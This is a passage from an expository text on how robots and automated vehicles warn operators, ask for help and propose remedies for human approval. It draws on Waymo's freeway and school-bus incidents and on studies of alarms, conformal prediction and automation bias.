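In the Bay Area, the cars were on freeways where Waymo had permission to operate, but the approved map did not protect them because it did not change when someone put out cones. The Phoenix closures had been planned in advance, so information about them existed before any car arrived. To use such information, Waymo introduced operational changes to identify planned construction zones beforehand. It also improved recognition and changed the priorities. The new software slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is sensible where missing a zone could kill a worker and a false detection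 causes a delay of a few minutes. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to the new recall documents reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In one of them, on 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

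On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. According to CBS News, the department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. Waymo also withdrew from freeways in its other markets, and a recall of 4,488 vehicles followed.

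Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closed-lane incidents, so the cars could still avoid harm after leaving the conditions they could handle. The incidents also don't show that the cars are dangerous on average. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. But an average over millions of ordinary miles is a poor measure of the risk to a road crew behind a row of cones. The cars also share their software, so this kind of error can occur in several of them on the same day, as it did on 18 May.

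In both rounds, Waymo's interim measure was to narrow its cars' operating limits. In May it restricted freeway driving, which an NHTSA letter describes as a change to the scope of operations, and in November it stopped driverless freeway trips altogether. It had responded to the floods similarly, by tightening weather limits and updating maps. A car can detect whether it is on a freeway far more reliably than whether a lane is closed. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

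## Warning the operator

A risk estimate does not help an operator who is looking at another screen. A Grade 2 robot decides when the operator should look, so its designers must make choices that the estimate does not settle.

An alarm is either on or off, so its designer has to choose a threshold. If the inspection robot sounds its alarm at a 20 per cent chance of tipping over, the operator hears nothing at 19 per cent and the same sound at 21 per cent and at 90. The designer also has to choose how early the alarm sounds. If a person and the robot are approaching each other at a combined 2 m/s, an alarm at 6 m leaves three seconds to react, but most people in a corridor will step aside in that time, so the alarm will usually turn out to be unnecessary. An alarm at 1 m will nearly always be justified, but it leaves only half a second to react.

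Every alarm also takes the operator's attention from something else. While the operator checks one robot, nobody is watching the other three. A false alarm immediately wastes several seconds of the operator's time, whereas a wrong estimate does no damage until somebody uses it.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

*Signal detection theory* describes how people or machines decide from ambiguous evidence whether something is present. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people work with unreliable aids, sets out the usual terms. An alarm during a real danger is a hit, and silence when there is no danger is a correct rejection. The two errors are a missed alarm, when the detector stays silent during a real danger, and a false alarm, when it sounds without one. How often each outcome occurs depends on the detector's sensitivity, which is how well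 its scores separate dangerous situations from safe ones, and on the threshold score that triggers an alarm. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better sensors or a better algorithm.

The number of false alarms an operator hears also depends on how common danger is. Suppose that danger arises in 1 of every 1,000 one-minute windows, and that the inspection robot's alarm detects 95 per cent of dangers and goes off in 2 per cent of safe windows. Over 100,000 windows, the alarm would on average detect 95 of 100 dangers and give 1,998 false alarms.

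| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous windows | 95 hits | 5 missed alarms |
| 99,900 safe windows | 1,998 false alarms | 97,902 correct rejections |

About 21 alarms are false for each true one, so the alarm's *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that are true, is about 4.5 per cent. An operator supervising four robots would hear about 40 alarms in an eight-hour shift, or one every 12 minutes, and about two would be real.

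Detecting more dangers would barely improve the alarm's positive predictive value, which would rise only to 4.8 per cent even if the alarm detected every one. The false-alarm rate matters far more because there are a thousand times as many safe windows as dangerous ones. If the scores for safe and dangerous windows follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until only 0.1 per cent of safe windows set off the alarm would make 42 per cent of alarms true, but it would also increase the share of dangers missed from 5 per cent to 27 per cent.

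Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The original alarm is right in 98 per cent of windows, but an alarm that never sounds would be right in 99.9 per cent.

Laboratory results can mislead for the same reason. Schuler notes that hazards are usually rare in the real world and that experimenters make them more common so that they have something to measure. Schuler's worked example has 100 cases, 40 of them dangerous, and a detector that catches 80 per cent of dangers and gives a false alarm in 40 per cent of safe cases. Its alarms are right 57 per cent of the time. If 1 in 1,000 cases were dangerous, the same detector's alarms would be right 0.2 per cent of the time.

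A false-alarm rate also means little unless it covers a stated period of time. A robot that scores its situation ten times a second makes 600 checks a minute. If each check had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 45 per cent of safe minutes would contain at least one. Successive checks resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be many times 0.1 per cent. Engineers can suppress brief false alarms by requiring the score to stay high for a second or two before the alarm sounds, but this leaves the operator that much less time to respond.

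### A limit on missed alarms

Most designers set a threshold by trying several on recorded data and picking one that looks acceptable. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, lets them choose a limit on missed alarms first and derive the threshold from it. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied it to robot warning systems. In its simplest form the procedure is short:

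1. Collect n runs that ended in danger, and note the highest risk score that the predictor gave in each while there was still time to act.
2. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Sound the alarm in future whenever the score reaches or exceeds the k-th lowest.

Now suppose that a new dangerous run occurs. Together with the recorded runs it makes n + 1 scores. If the new run is of the same kind as the others, there is no reason to expect its score in any particular place in the order, so each of the n + 1 places is equally likely. The alarm misses the run only if its score is below the k-th lowest recorded score, which means that it takes one of the lowest k places. Therefore

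P(missed alarm) ≤ k / (n + 1).

The two sides are equal unless some scores tie. With n = 99 and k = 5, the limit is 5/100, or 5 per cent. A larger k raises the threshold, which allows more missed alarms and produces fewer false ones. Luo and colleagues score safety instead of risk, so their rule reverses the direction of this one, with a small correction for ties.

The derivation does not depend on how good the predictor is. Luo and colleagues showed this on a dataset of synthetic objects, using a program that predicts whether a robot gripper will pick up an object. With the limit on missed alarms set at 5 per cent, the system missed 5 per cent of the failed grasps and gave false alarms on 11 per cent of the successful ones. At 10 per cent, it missed 10 per cent and gave false alarms on 4 per cent. When they replaced the program's scores with random numbers, the missed alarms stayed within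 the limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90 and 95 per cent, because the only way to catch nearly every failure with a useless score is to sound the alarm nearly every time.

The guarantee therefore covers only half the problem. A false-alarm rate of 11 per cent may be tolerable in a warehouse where grasps often fail. If only 1 in 1,000 windows contained danger, the same rate would produce about 116 false alarms for each true one.

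Luo and colleagues got much better results on recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore. Their system used an existing program's predictions of where other road users would go to warn when one was about to come too close. With only 50 to 70 dangerous examples to set the threshold, it kept missed alarms within the limit and false alarms well below 1 per cent.

The guarantee needs so few examples because it is weaker than it sounds. An alarm that misses 5 per cent of dangers would still catch all 30 dangers in a test about one time in five, so passing that test proves little about a particular alarm. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) points out that the conformal limit applies to the average miss rate over all the sets of recordings that engineers might have collected. With 99 runs and k = 5, nine sets out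 of ten will give a threshold that misses between about 2 and 9 per cent of dangers. A 5 per cent limit requires at least 19 runs, and with 19 runs and k = 1, one set in twenty will give a threshold that misses about 15 per cent or more.

Feldman and colleagues use the method to learn what counts as danger. A person watches a robot's runs and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The program stores the state at each stop and sounds an alarm when the robot comes close enough to one of these states. About 25 unsafe runs were enough for a useful system, and in one test it predicted from camera images when a drone would fail to fly through a gate. Designers can also choose when the alarm sounds. It comes earlier if the person watching is cautious and stops the runs sooner, or if engineers mark a state several steps before the failure.

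### When recorded dangers are a poor guide

The argument depends on the new run being interchangeable with the recorded ones, which statisticians call *exchangeability*. It still holds if the proportion of dangerous runs changes, because the threshold depends only on those runs, but not if the dangers themselves change.

This is doubtful at the edge of the operating envelope, where the robot meets conditions that the recorded runs don't cover. If all 99 recorded runs ended on ramps, they contain no information about a rusted floor plate. The predictor may give the plate a lower score than it gave any ramp, and the operator will then get no warning, even though the documentation still states the 5 per cent limit.

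Good warnings can gradually increase the share of dangers that come from unrecorded causes. For example, once operators learn to keep the robot off steep ramps, ramps cause fewer of the remaining dangers. Luo and colleagues suggest future work on how a warning system affects the behaviour it is meant to predict.

When conditions change, they recommend collecting a new set of recordings, which they consider practical because the method needs so few. It is practical for cars that come too close to each other, which happens often and usually harmlessly, but fifty near-falls from a gantry would be harder to record. Feldman and colleagues suggest collecting the runs in simulation where necessary, with starting conditions that match those expected in use, but this requires knowing those conditions in advance.

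Even when the new dangers resemble the old ones, the limit on missed dangers applies to all of them together. Suppose 10 out of every 100 dangers arise in the dark, where the robot's cameras work badly. An alarm that misses 5 per cent overall could miss half of the dangers in the dark and none in the light. Luo and colleagues mention a similar case, a driver warning whose guarantee would hold equally in rain and in dry weather, but leave it for later research.

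The limit holds for each danger separately, so missed alarms can also come in clusters, where one miss may make another more likely. Luo and colleagues argue that clustering matters little to a driver who may never be in more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. They found little sign of it in their traffic data, but the Waymo cars that entered the same kind of closed lane on the same day show that it can happen.

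### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Whether 21 false alarms for each true one is too many depends on how the operator handles them. If checking an alarm takes ten seconds, the operator spends less than four minutes checking for each real danger. That seems worthwhile to protect an expensive robot, provided the operator checks later alarms in the shift as carefully as the first.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) looked for the reliability below which an automatic aid stops being worth having. They gathered 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one, and scored each comparison by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse. A line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77. Above that point, an aid was more likely to help than to harm.

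Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) tested this threshold again in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The agency wanted to know whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to appear on air traffic controllers' radar screens, since controllers generally thought it gave too many false alerts. Rein and colleagues dropped some of the earlier studies, added others, and measured the size of each effect, not just whether it was significant. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the crossing point at 65 per cent, close to the earlier figure. But their confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent, and there would be no crossing point without two studies by the same research group on similar flight tasks, which supplied all the cases in which an aid did harm.

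The figure of about 70 per cent is rough and easy to misapply, because reliability here means the share of all cases, including uneventful ones, in which the aid is right. By that measure the inspection robot's alarm is 98 per cent reliable and easily passes the threshold, although more than 95 per cent of its alarms are false. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with the aircraft program, which exceeded the threshold only when they credited it for every pair of aircraft about which it correctly gave no warning. They also looked for a minimum positive predictive value, which would be more useful to a designer, but the studies showed no reliable relation between that value and the benefit of the aid.

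Researchers distinguish *compliance*, acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, carrying on when it is silent. Schuler describes a flight simulation by Dixon and colleagues (2007) that included two aids, each 60 per cent reliable. People relied less on the aid whose only errors were missed failures. The aid whose only errors were false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and people using it steered worse than those with no aid. Other results suggest that misses can do more damage. Student pilots watching for traffic did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for each miss than with one that made both errors equally often. In a simulated chemical plant, people reacted more strongly to small changes in the rate of misses than to changes in the rate of false alarms. Which error does more damage seems to depend on the task and on the consequences of an unnecessary response.

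The most useful finding for robot designers is that people ignore far fewer alarms when they can check them. Manzey and colleagues (2014), whose experiments Schuler also reviews, had people run a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task, with alarms that were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. When most alarms were false and participants couldn't check them, many stopped responding. Letting them look at the underlying readings helped, even if looking took more effort, but they started ignoring alarms again when the second task became harder.

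The inspection robot should therefore send each alarm with the information needed to check it, such as the camera image and the tilt reading. This will work better for an operator with one robot than for an operator with four, whose situation is much like that of the participants with the harder second task.

People also misjudge aids in both directions. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may go on depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75 per cent, even when they would do better to ignore it. On the other hand, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports an experiment with a sensitive aid that gave its degree of certainty with each judgement. The participants made such poor use of it that they did substantially worse than pairs of people working together. Telling people how often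 alarms are right may help a little. In Schuler's experiments, participants who had that information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to find out by experience. (Trust after false alarms is a subject of its own.)

### Robots that ask for help

A warning of danger is similar to a request for help, and much recent work on robots concerns requests for help. A robot that learns a task by imitating people can ask a person to take the controls when it gets into difficulty, and then learn from what the person does. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the operator decides what share of moments may bring a request, for example 1 per cent, and the program sets its thresholds for asking accordingly.

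The program requests help when either novelty or what Hoque and colleagues call risk is high. To detect novelty, it trains several versions of the robot's policy on different samples of the same demonstrations. If the versions disagree about what to do next, the robot is probably in a situation the demonstrations did not cover. Risk is one minus an estimate of the chance of completing the task, so it predicts failure and takes no account of harm. The program checks risk as well as novelty because a familiar situation, such as fitting a ring over a peg, can still be difficult. With a budget of 1 per cent, the thresholds for novelty and risk are each set at the level that only 1 per cent of past situations exceeded. To prevent control from switching rapidly between robot and person, the robot takes over again only when its estimated risk has dropped below the median and its own choice of action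 is close to the person's.

In simulation, a robot trained this way to put a ring on a peg succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help. It succeeded in 49 when the program used only novelty or only risk, and in 57 when a person decided when to step in during training.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once. They also played a memory game with cards, except in the HG-DAgger version, where they decided when to step in and watched the robots continuously.

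| Method | Who decides when to step in | Interventions | Tasks completed | Pairs of cards found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The people who watched all the time did no better than those who waited for LazyDAgger's requests, and much worse than those who waited for ThriftyDAgger's. This supports treating warning as a separate grade, though the evidence comes from one simulated task and ten participants. SafeDAgger, which requested help most often, did worst on both the robots' task and the game.

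The conformal method limits missed alarms, however many false alarms result, while ThriftyDAgger limits how often the robot contacts the operator, however many difficulties it misses. With a given predictor, a designer can set only one of these limits. A budget on the operator's time makes sense for a robot that only stands idle while it waits, as these robots did. It is hard to defend for a robot four metres from a ramp, because the number of dangers does not depend on how much time the operator has.

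### Whether the operator can help

Both methods assume that the operator's help will be worth having. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) question this in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, because earlier work found that some human interventions were unnecessary or made things worse. Their robot explores unknown terrain, and a remote operator can guide it by placing waypoints on a map. A neural network uses the robot's recent movements and local map to decide at each moment whether to alert the operator. During training, the network also learns to predict how much progress the robot will make by itself and how much it will make if a person intervenes.

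Jiang and colleagues trained the network on 134 recorded missions in simulation. It received a reward when the robot explored new ground, and a reward at least six times larger when an alert led to an intervention that produced progress. It lost points when an intervention achieved nothing, or when nobody responded to an alert and the robot made progress anyway.

They then tested it on a real Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, outdoors. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised three 10-minute missions in random order. In one mission the robot sent no alerts. In another it followed fixed rules, sending an alert if it moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third it used the learned policy. Throughout, participants also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch the map all the time. The table gives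 the averages.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per mission | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored per alert (m²) | – | 49.8 | 73.1 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX questionnaire) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants explored significantly more ground and reported significantly less workload with the learned alerts than in either of the other conditions. Having no alerts was the most tiring, presumably because people had to keep checking the map to see whether the robot was stuck. Several participants said alerts helped most when they were busy with the photographs. The robot started moving again sooner after a learned alert (11 seconds against 14), but that difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in trust or in how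 useful people found the alerts.

The area explored per alert is the total area explored in the mission divided by the number of alerts, so a policy that sent a third fewer alerts and changed nothing else would raise it by half. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a measure of the whole mission, not of what each alert achieved. Their simulation test gives better evidence of an alert's effect. They replayed 40 situations twice, once with human help and once without, and the help added an average of 7.7 m² to the area explored.

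The trial with the real robot does not show how much of the gain came from predicting whether help would be useful, because the fixed rules differed from the learned policy in many other ways. The simulations are more informative because Jiang and colleagues also used them to test a simple rule that sent an alert only when the robot was unlikely to progress alone and a person was likely to help. In simulation, the learned policy explored more area than the fixed rules, and the simple rule achieved more than half of that gain with both simulated experts and simulated novices. However, the simulated operators always responded immediately, unlike real ones.

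The same reasoning applies to warnings about harm. An alert is worth sending when

p × L × h > c,

where p is the probability of harm if nobody steps in, L is its severity, h is the share of that expected harm that the operator would prevent, and c is the cost of the interruption in the same units. Suppose that tipping over on the ramp would cost 50 units and has a probability of 30 per cent, so the expected harm is 15. If the operator is free and would prevent 60 per cent of it, the alert is worth 9 units, far more than a brief interruption. If the operator is busy freeing another robot and will not look up for ten seconds, h is close to zero and the alert achieves almost nothing, although the risk is exactly as high as before. A threshold on risk alone treats the two cases alike. (How long people need to take over is a question for the study of handovers.)

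A low h is a reason to find another remedy, such as an earlier alarm, a second operator or permission for the robot to brake, rather than to withhold the warning. Operators have seldom dealt with the rarest dangers, so a policy that learns from past interventions has little evidence that they can help and may give no warning in those cases. The operator may also be able to do something that is not in the records, such as telephoning the people on the walkway. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn that fewer interventions may reduce costs but that withholding necessary assistance can undermine safety.

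Jiang and colleagues' robot lost time when it asked for help too late, but nobody was in danger. A designer can reasonably use predicted helpfulness to decide whether a robot should make requests of that kind. For alarms about injury, it would be safer to base the decision to sound the alarm on the risk alone, and to use predicted helpfulness only to choose whom to alert, how early and with what information.

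## Proposing a mitigation for a person to approve

An operator who answers an alarm still has to think of a remedy, often within a few seconds. A Grade 3 robot sends a remedy with the alarm, so the operator only has to judge it. This saves time, but people in a hurry often miss flaws in a machine's plan.

### What the operator has to supply

Messages from a robot differ in how much they leave to the operator and in what happens if the operator doesn't answer.

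| Message from the inspection robot | What the operator supplies | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Warning: 30 per cent chance of tipping on the ramp ahead | A remedy | The robot drives on |
| Question: is the ramp wet? | A fact | The robot uses its own estimate, or waits |
| Single recommendation: fold the arm and take the left-hand corridor | Yes or no | The robot does not take the corridor |
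| Ranked list: corridor, stop, or ramp with the arm folded | A choice | The robot takes none of the options |
| Plan with a veto: taking the corridor in five seconds | An objection, if there is one | The robot takes the corridor |

An operator can answer a single recommendation quickly but may not consider alternatives, such as stopping. A ranked list shows the alternatives but takes longer to read. If the robot asks a question instead, the operator does not approve any action. The robot decides what to do with the answer, and the operator may not know what depends on it.

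### Approval and veto

Aviation researchers use *management by consent* for automation that acts only after a person approves, and *management by exception* for automation that acts unless a person objects. Suppose that 90 of every 100 proposals are good, that one in five gets no answer in time, and that the operator judges the others correctly. Under consent, 18 good remedies go unused. Under exception, the robot carries out those 18 and also 2 bad ones. Exception is therefore better unless carrying out a bad remedy does more than nine times as much harm as leaving a good one unused. If the robot can safely stop and wait, leaving a remedy unused does little harm, and consent is usually the better rule.

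Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared consent, exception and manual control in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, in which people supervised simulated remotely operated aircraft. Consent had some clear performance advantages over the other two. This evidence comes from one simulated task, and the results could differ with a shorter time limit or a more reliable machine.

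Consent only works as a safeguard if people notice bad proposals. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the automated flight systems carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the proposed action. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation would achieve a sound goal. All the flights used management by consent, so the experiment doesn't show whether a veto would have worked better.

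An automated system can do something very different from what its operator intended. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a 1992 accident near Strasbourg in which the crew of an Airbus A320 tried to program a descent at an angle of 3.0 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode and took the entry as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. Operators can also miss side effects. When a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions on the route, and pilots often don't notice because they don't expect it. If the inspection robot's detour would drop two valves from its list, the proposal should therefore include that fact.

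### Deriving proposals from a model of hazards

Engineers can write down in advance which mitigations apply to which hazards, in a model that a robot could consult while it works. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) sets out a mathematical framework for such models. Its basic unit is a *risk factor*, which divides the possible states of the robot and its surroundings into a safe region, a risky region and an unlabelled region. An *endangerment* is an event that leads from the safe region to the risky one, and a mitigation leads back.

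For the inspection robot, tipping could be one risk factor and losing the radio link another. Driving onto the ramp is an endangerment for tipping, and backing down is a mitigation. The detour through the corridor also avoids tipping, but it is an endangerment for the link if thick walls block the radio there. A program that models only tipping would rate the two mitigations equally, while one that combines both factors can rank backing down first.

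To rank remedies, the program must order states from worse to better. A state with no risk of tipping or of losing the link is better than a state with one of those risks, but deciding which risk is worse requires a judgement of severity. Gleirscher therefore treats both qualitative orders, which can leave such pairs of states unranked, and quantitative ones. Gleirscher also reviews related work by Machin and colleagues (2018), who compute the smallest series of interventions that brings a robot from a warning state to the nearest safe one.

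An engineer can trace each of these proposals to a written rule and check, before the robot sets out, whether every known danger has a remedy. But the robot can propose only mitigations that someone has thought of. Gleirscher takes what he calls a permissive approach, in which analysts identify dangerous states one after another and shrink the safe region accordingly. Nobody has identified the rusted floor plate, so the model contains no mitigation for it. The framework's proofs and examples support its consistency but don't show how well the mitigations would work on a real robot.

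### Proposals from vision-language models

A *vision-language model*, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text, can suggest a correction for a failure that no engineer has listed. To learn this it needs examples of failures paired with the right correction, which are rare, and causing failures on purpose can damage the robot. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis*, made such pairs artificially from recordings of successful runs. Their method, Dream2Fix, has four steps:

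1. Find the moment in a successful run when the gripper opens or closes.
2. Alter the commands around that moment, so that the gripper closes late, too weakly or not at all, or the arm is a little to one side.
3. Use a *world model*, a network that generates video of what a robot's commands would lead to, to produce a video of the failed run.
4. Work out the correction from the alteration. If the program moved the arm two steps to the right, the correction is two steps to the left.

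Automated checks removed 41.9 per cent of the videos, such as those in which the arm moved in a way a real arm could not. Li and colleagues trained a vision-language model on the more than 120,000 pairs that remained. They tested it on other generated videos and on 100 recordings of a real Franka arm doing ten tasks.

| Model | Generated videos: outcome judged correctly | Generated videos: correction score | Real runs: outcome judged correctly | Real runs: correction score |
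|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.7% | 14.3% | 93.0% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 19.7% | 72.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.9% | 17.9% | 98.0% | 37.4% |
| Dream2Fix | 95.0% | 81.3% | 82.0% | 47.2% |

On the real runs, Gemini-3-Flash was almost always right about whether the arm had succeeded, but its corrections scored only 37.4 per cent. A model that gives good warnings may therefore give poor proposals. Dream2Fix had the best correction score in both tests, though its score fell by more than a third on real runs.

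Even 47.2 per cent overstates performance, because the score includes partial credit. When the arm was off to one side, a model earned a quarter of the score for naming the type of failure, a quarter for naming the stage when it happened, and a quarter for the correction along each of two axes. A model that got the type and stage right but moved the arm the wrong way along both axes would score 50 per cent.

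Success on a real robot is a better test. Li and colleagues had an arm carry out the corrections without human approval and counted how often it then completed the task. Dream2Fix succeeded 46 per cent of the time on failures from their real recordings and 40 per cent on failures of the robot policy OpenVLA, compared with 36 and 30 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash. Each setting had 50 runs, so a gap of ten points is about five runs and could be due to chance.

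More than half of these corrections failed. That matters little if an arm can try again to pick up a cup, but the operator of a robot on a gantry would need to know whether a proposed correction would work. Dream2Fix outputs the type of failure and the correction, but not a confidence level or the harm that a wrong correction could do.

*Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) takes its examples from real failures. Its dataset has 5,202 recorded runs and 58,128 questions and answers about them. The resulting model, ViFailback-8B, explains a failure in text and produces visual symbols that show the corrective movement. In experiments with a real robot, it helped a vision-language-action policy recover. An operator could probably check a symbol faster than an instruction to move three steps along the y-axis, but the experiments didn't test whether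 the model helps a person.

### When several options remain plausible

A robot that asks for approval every time soon uses up its operator's attention. KnowNo, a method from Ren, Dixit and colleagues' *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), lets a robot ask only when it cannot narrow its options down to one. In one example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter.

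KnowNo has a language model write several possible next actions as a multiple-choice question and score each one. It discards every option below a threshold. If one option is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose. Engineers set the threshold by conformal prediction, as Luo and colleagues did for alarms, but using situations where they know the right action. The right action will pass the threshold in, for example, 95 per cent of new situations of the same kind.

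Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the inspection robot's model assigns 0.55 to the corridor, 0.30 to stopping and 0.15 to the ramp. The corridor and stopping both pass the threshold, so the robot asks a person to choose. If the corridor had 0.85 and nothing else passed 0.2, the robot would take the corridor without asking. KnowNo is at Grade 3 when more than one option passes the threshold and at Grade 4 when only one does.

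The 95 per cent figure covers only whether the right action is among the remaining options, not whether the operator picks it. The threshold also doesn't depend on severity, so the robot needs the same certainty to climb a ramp above a walkway as to choose a bowl. A designer could require approval for any option whose worst outcome is serious harm, however high its score.

### A proposal for the ramp

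The inspection robot is again four metres from the ramp. A useful proposal might contain these options, with invented figures:

| Option | Chance of tipping | Time needed | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fold the arm and take the corridor | 0.02% | 3 minutes | The map is two days old, and something may block the corridor |
| 2. Stop on the level floor | Almost none | Until the operator is free | None known |
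| 3. Fold the arm and climb the ramp | 2% if dry, 8% if wet | 40 seconds | The camera cannot tell whether the ramp is wet |

The last column lets the operator contribute what they know. An operator who knows that cleaners hosed down the ramp that morning can rule out option 3, and one who saw a pallet in the corridor can rule out option 1. A single figure such as "3 per cent" for the ramp would hide the fact the decision depends on.

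If the robot halves its speed when it sends the proposal, the operator has about 15 seconds to answer instead of seven. The message should show a countdown and what will happen when it ends. Here the robot stops before the ramp. This response is fixed, so the robot remains at Grade 3.

The proposal also needs an expiry time. If the operator takes a minute to approve the corridor, a technician may have walked into it by then. The robot should check the corridor again before it moves and send a new proposal if the situation has changed.

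### Whether approval adds safety

Approval prevents harm only if operators reject enough bad proposals to make up for the good ones they reject by mistake. Suppose 10 per cent of proposals are bad, and carrying out a bad one causes 10 units of harm while carrying out a good one causes none. Rejecting any proposal leaves the robot in the original danger, which causes 4 units of harm.

| Who decides | Bad proposals rejected | Good proposals rejected | Average harm per proposal |
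|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Attentive operator | 60% | 5% | 0.82 |
| Hurried operator | 10% | 5% | 1.12 |

With the hurried operator, the robot does more harm than it would alone, even though a person has approved everything it does. Counting approvals would not reveal the difference. To measure it, a company would have to slip some bad proposals into training sessions and count how many the operators reject.

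Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking it *automation bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People without it did better on the monitoring task. People with it missed events that it failed to point out and followed wrong recommendations, even when they contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct.

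Professional training doesn't remove the problem, as Olson and Sarter's pilots show. Olson attributes part of it to the way pilots monitor automated cockpits. They check the indications that should confirm what they expect instead of scanning all the instruments, so they tend to miss anything else the automation does. Display design also contributes. In one simulator study he reviews, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

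These results are a reason to send the camera image with a proposal, as with an alarm, so that the operator has a chance to notice the pallet. Designers can also have the operator give a judgement before seeing the robot's recommendation, but there is hardly time for that at the ramp.

### The school bus in Austin

In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker answered a question incorrectly. This sequence comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

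At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, the bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The Waymo car, coming the other way with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

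The car had correctly stopped before it asked for help, and the person gave the wrong answer. But the software had already made a different error when it decided alone. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. It had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, two months before the car in Austin acted on an agent's answer and passed the bus.

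In a letter of 17 February 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said its agents give a car data or advice, "which the ADS [automated driving system] then decides whether to use or reject" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026, published with other companies' replies). It does not describe them as approving anything. Waymo also said that agents don't monitor cars continuously. They respond to a request from a car, usually for a few seconds, and then return to a general pool. *Advice, not control* (2026), a public statement Waymo made the same day, describes the same arrangement.

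This reverses the roles at Grade 3, where the robot proposes and the person decides. Nuro's remote assistants also give only limited input, and the company designed its system to override any input that could create a risk. But Tesla lets its remote operators change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph.

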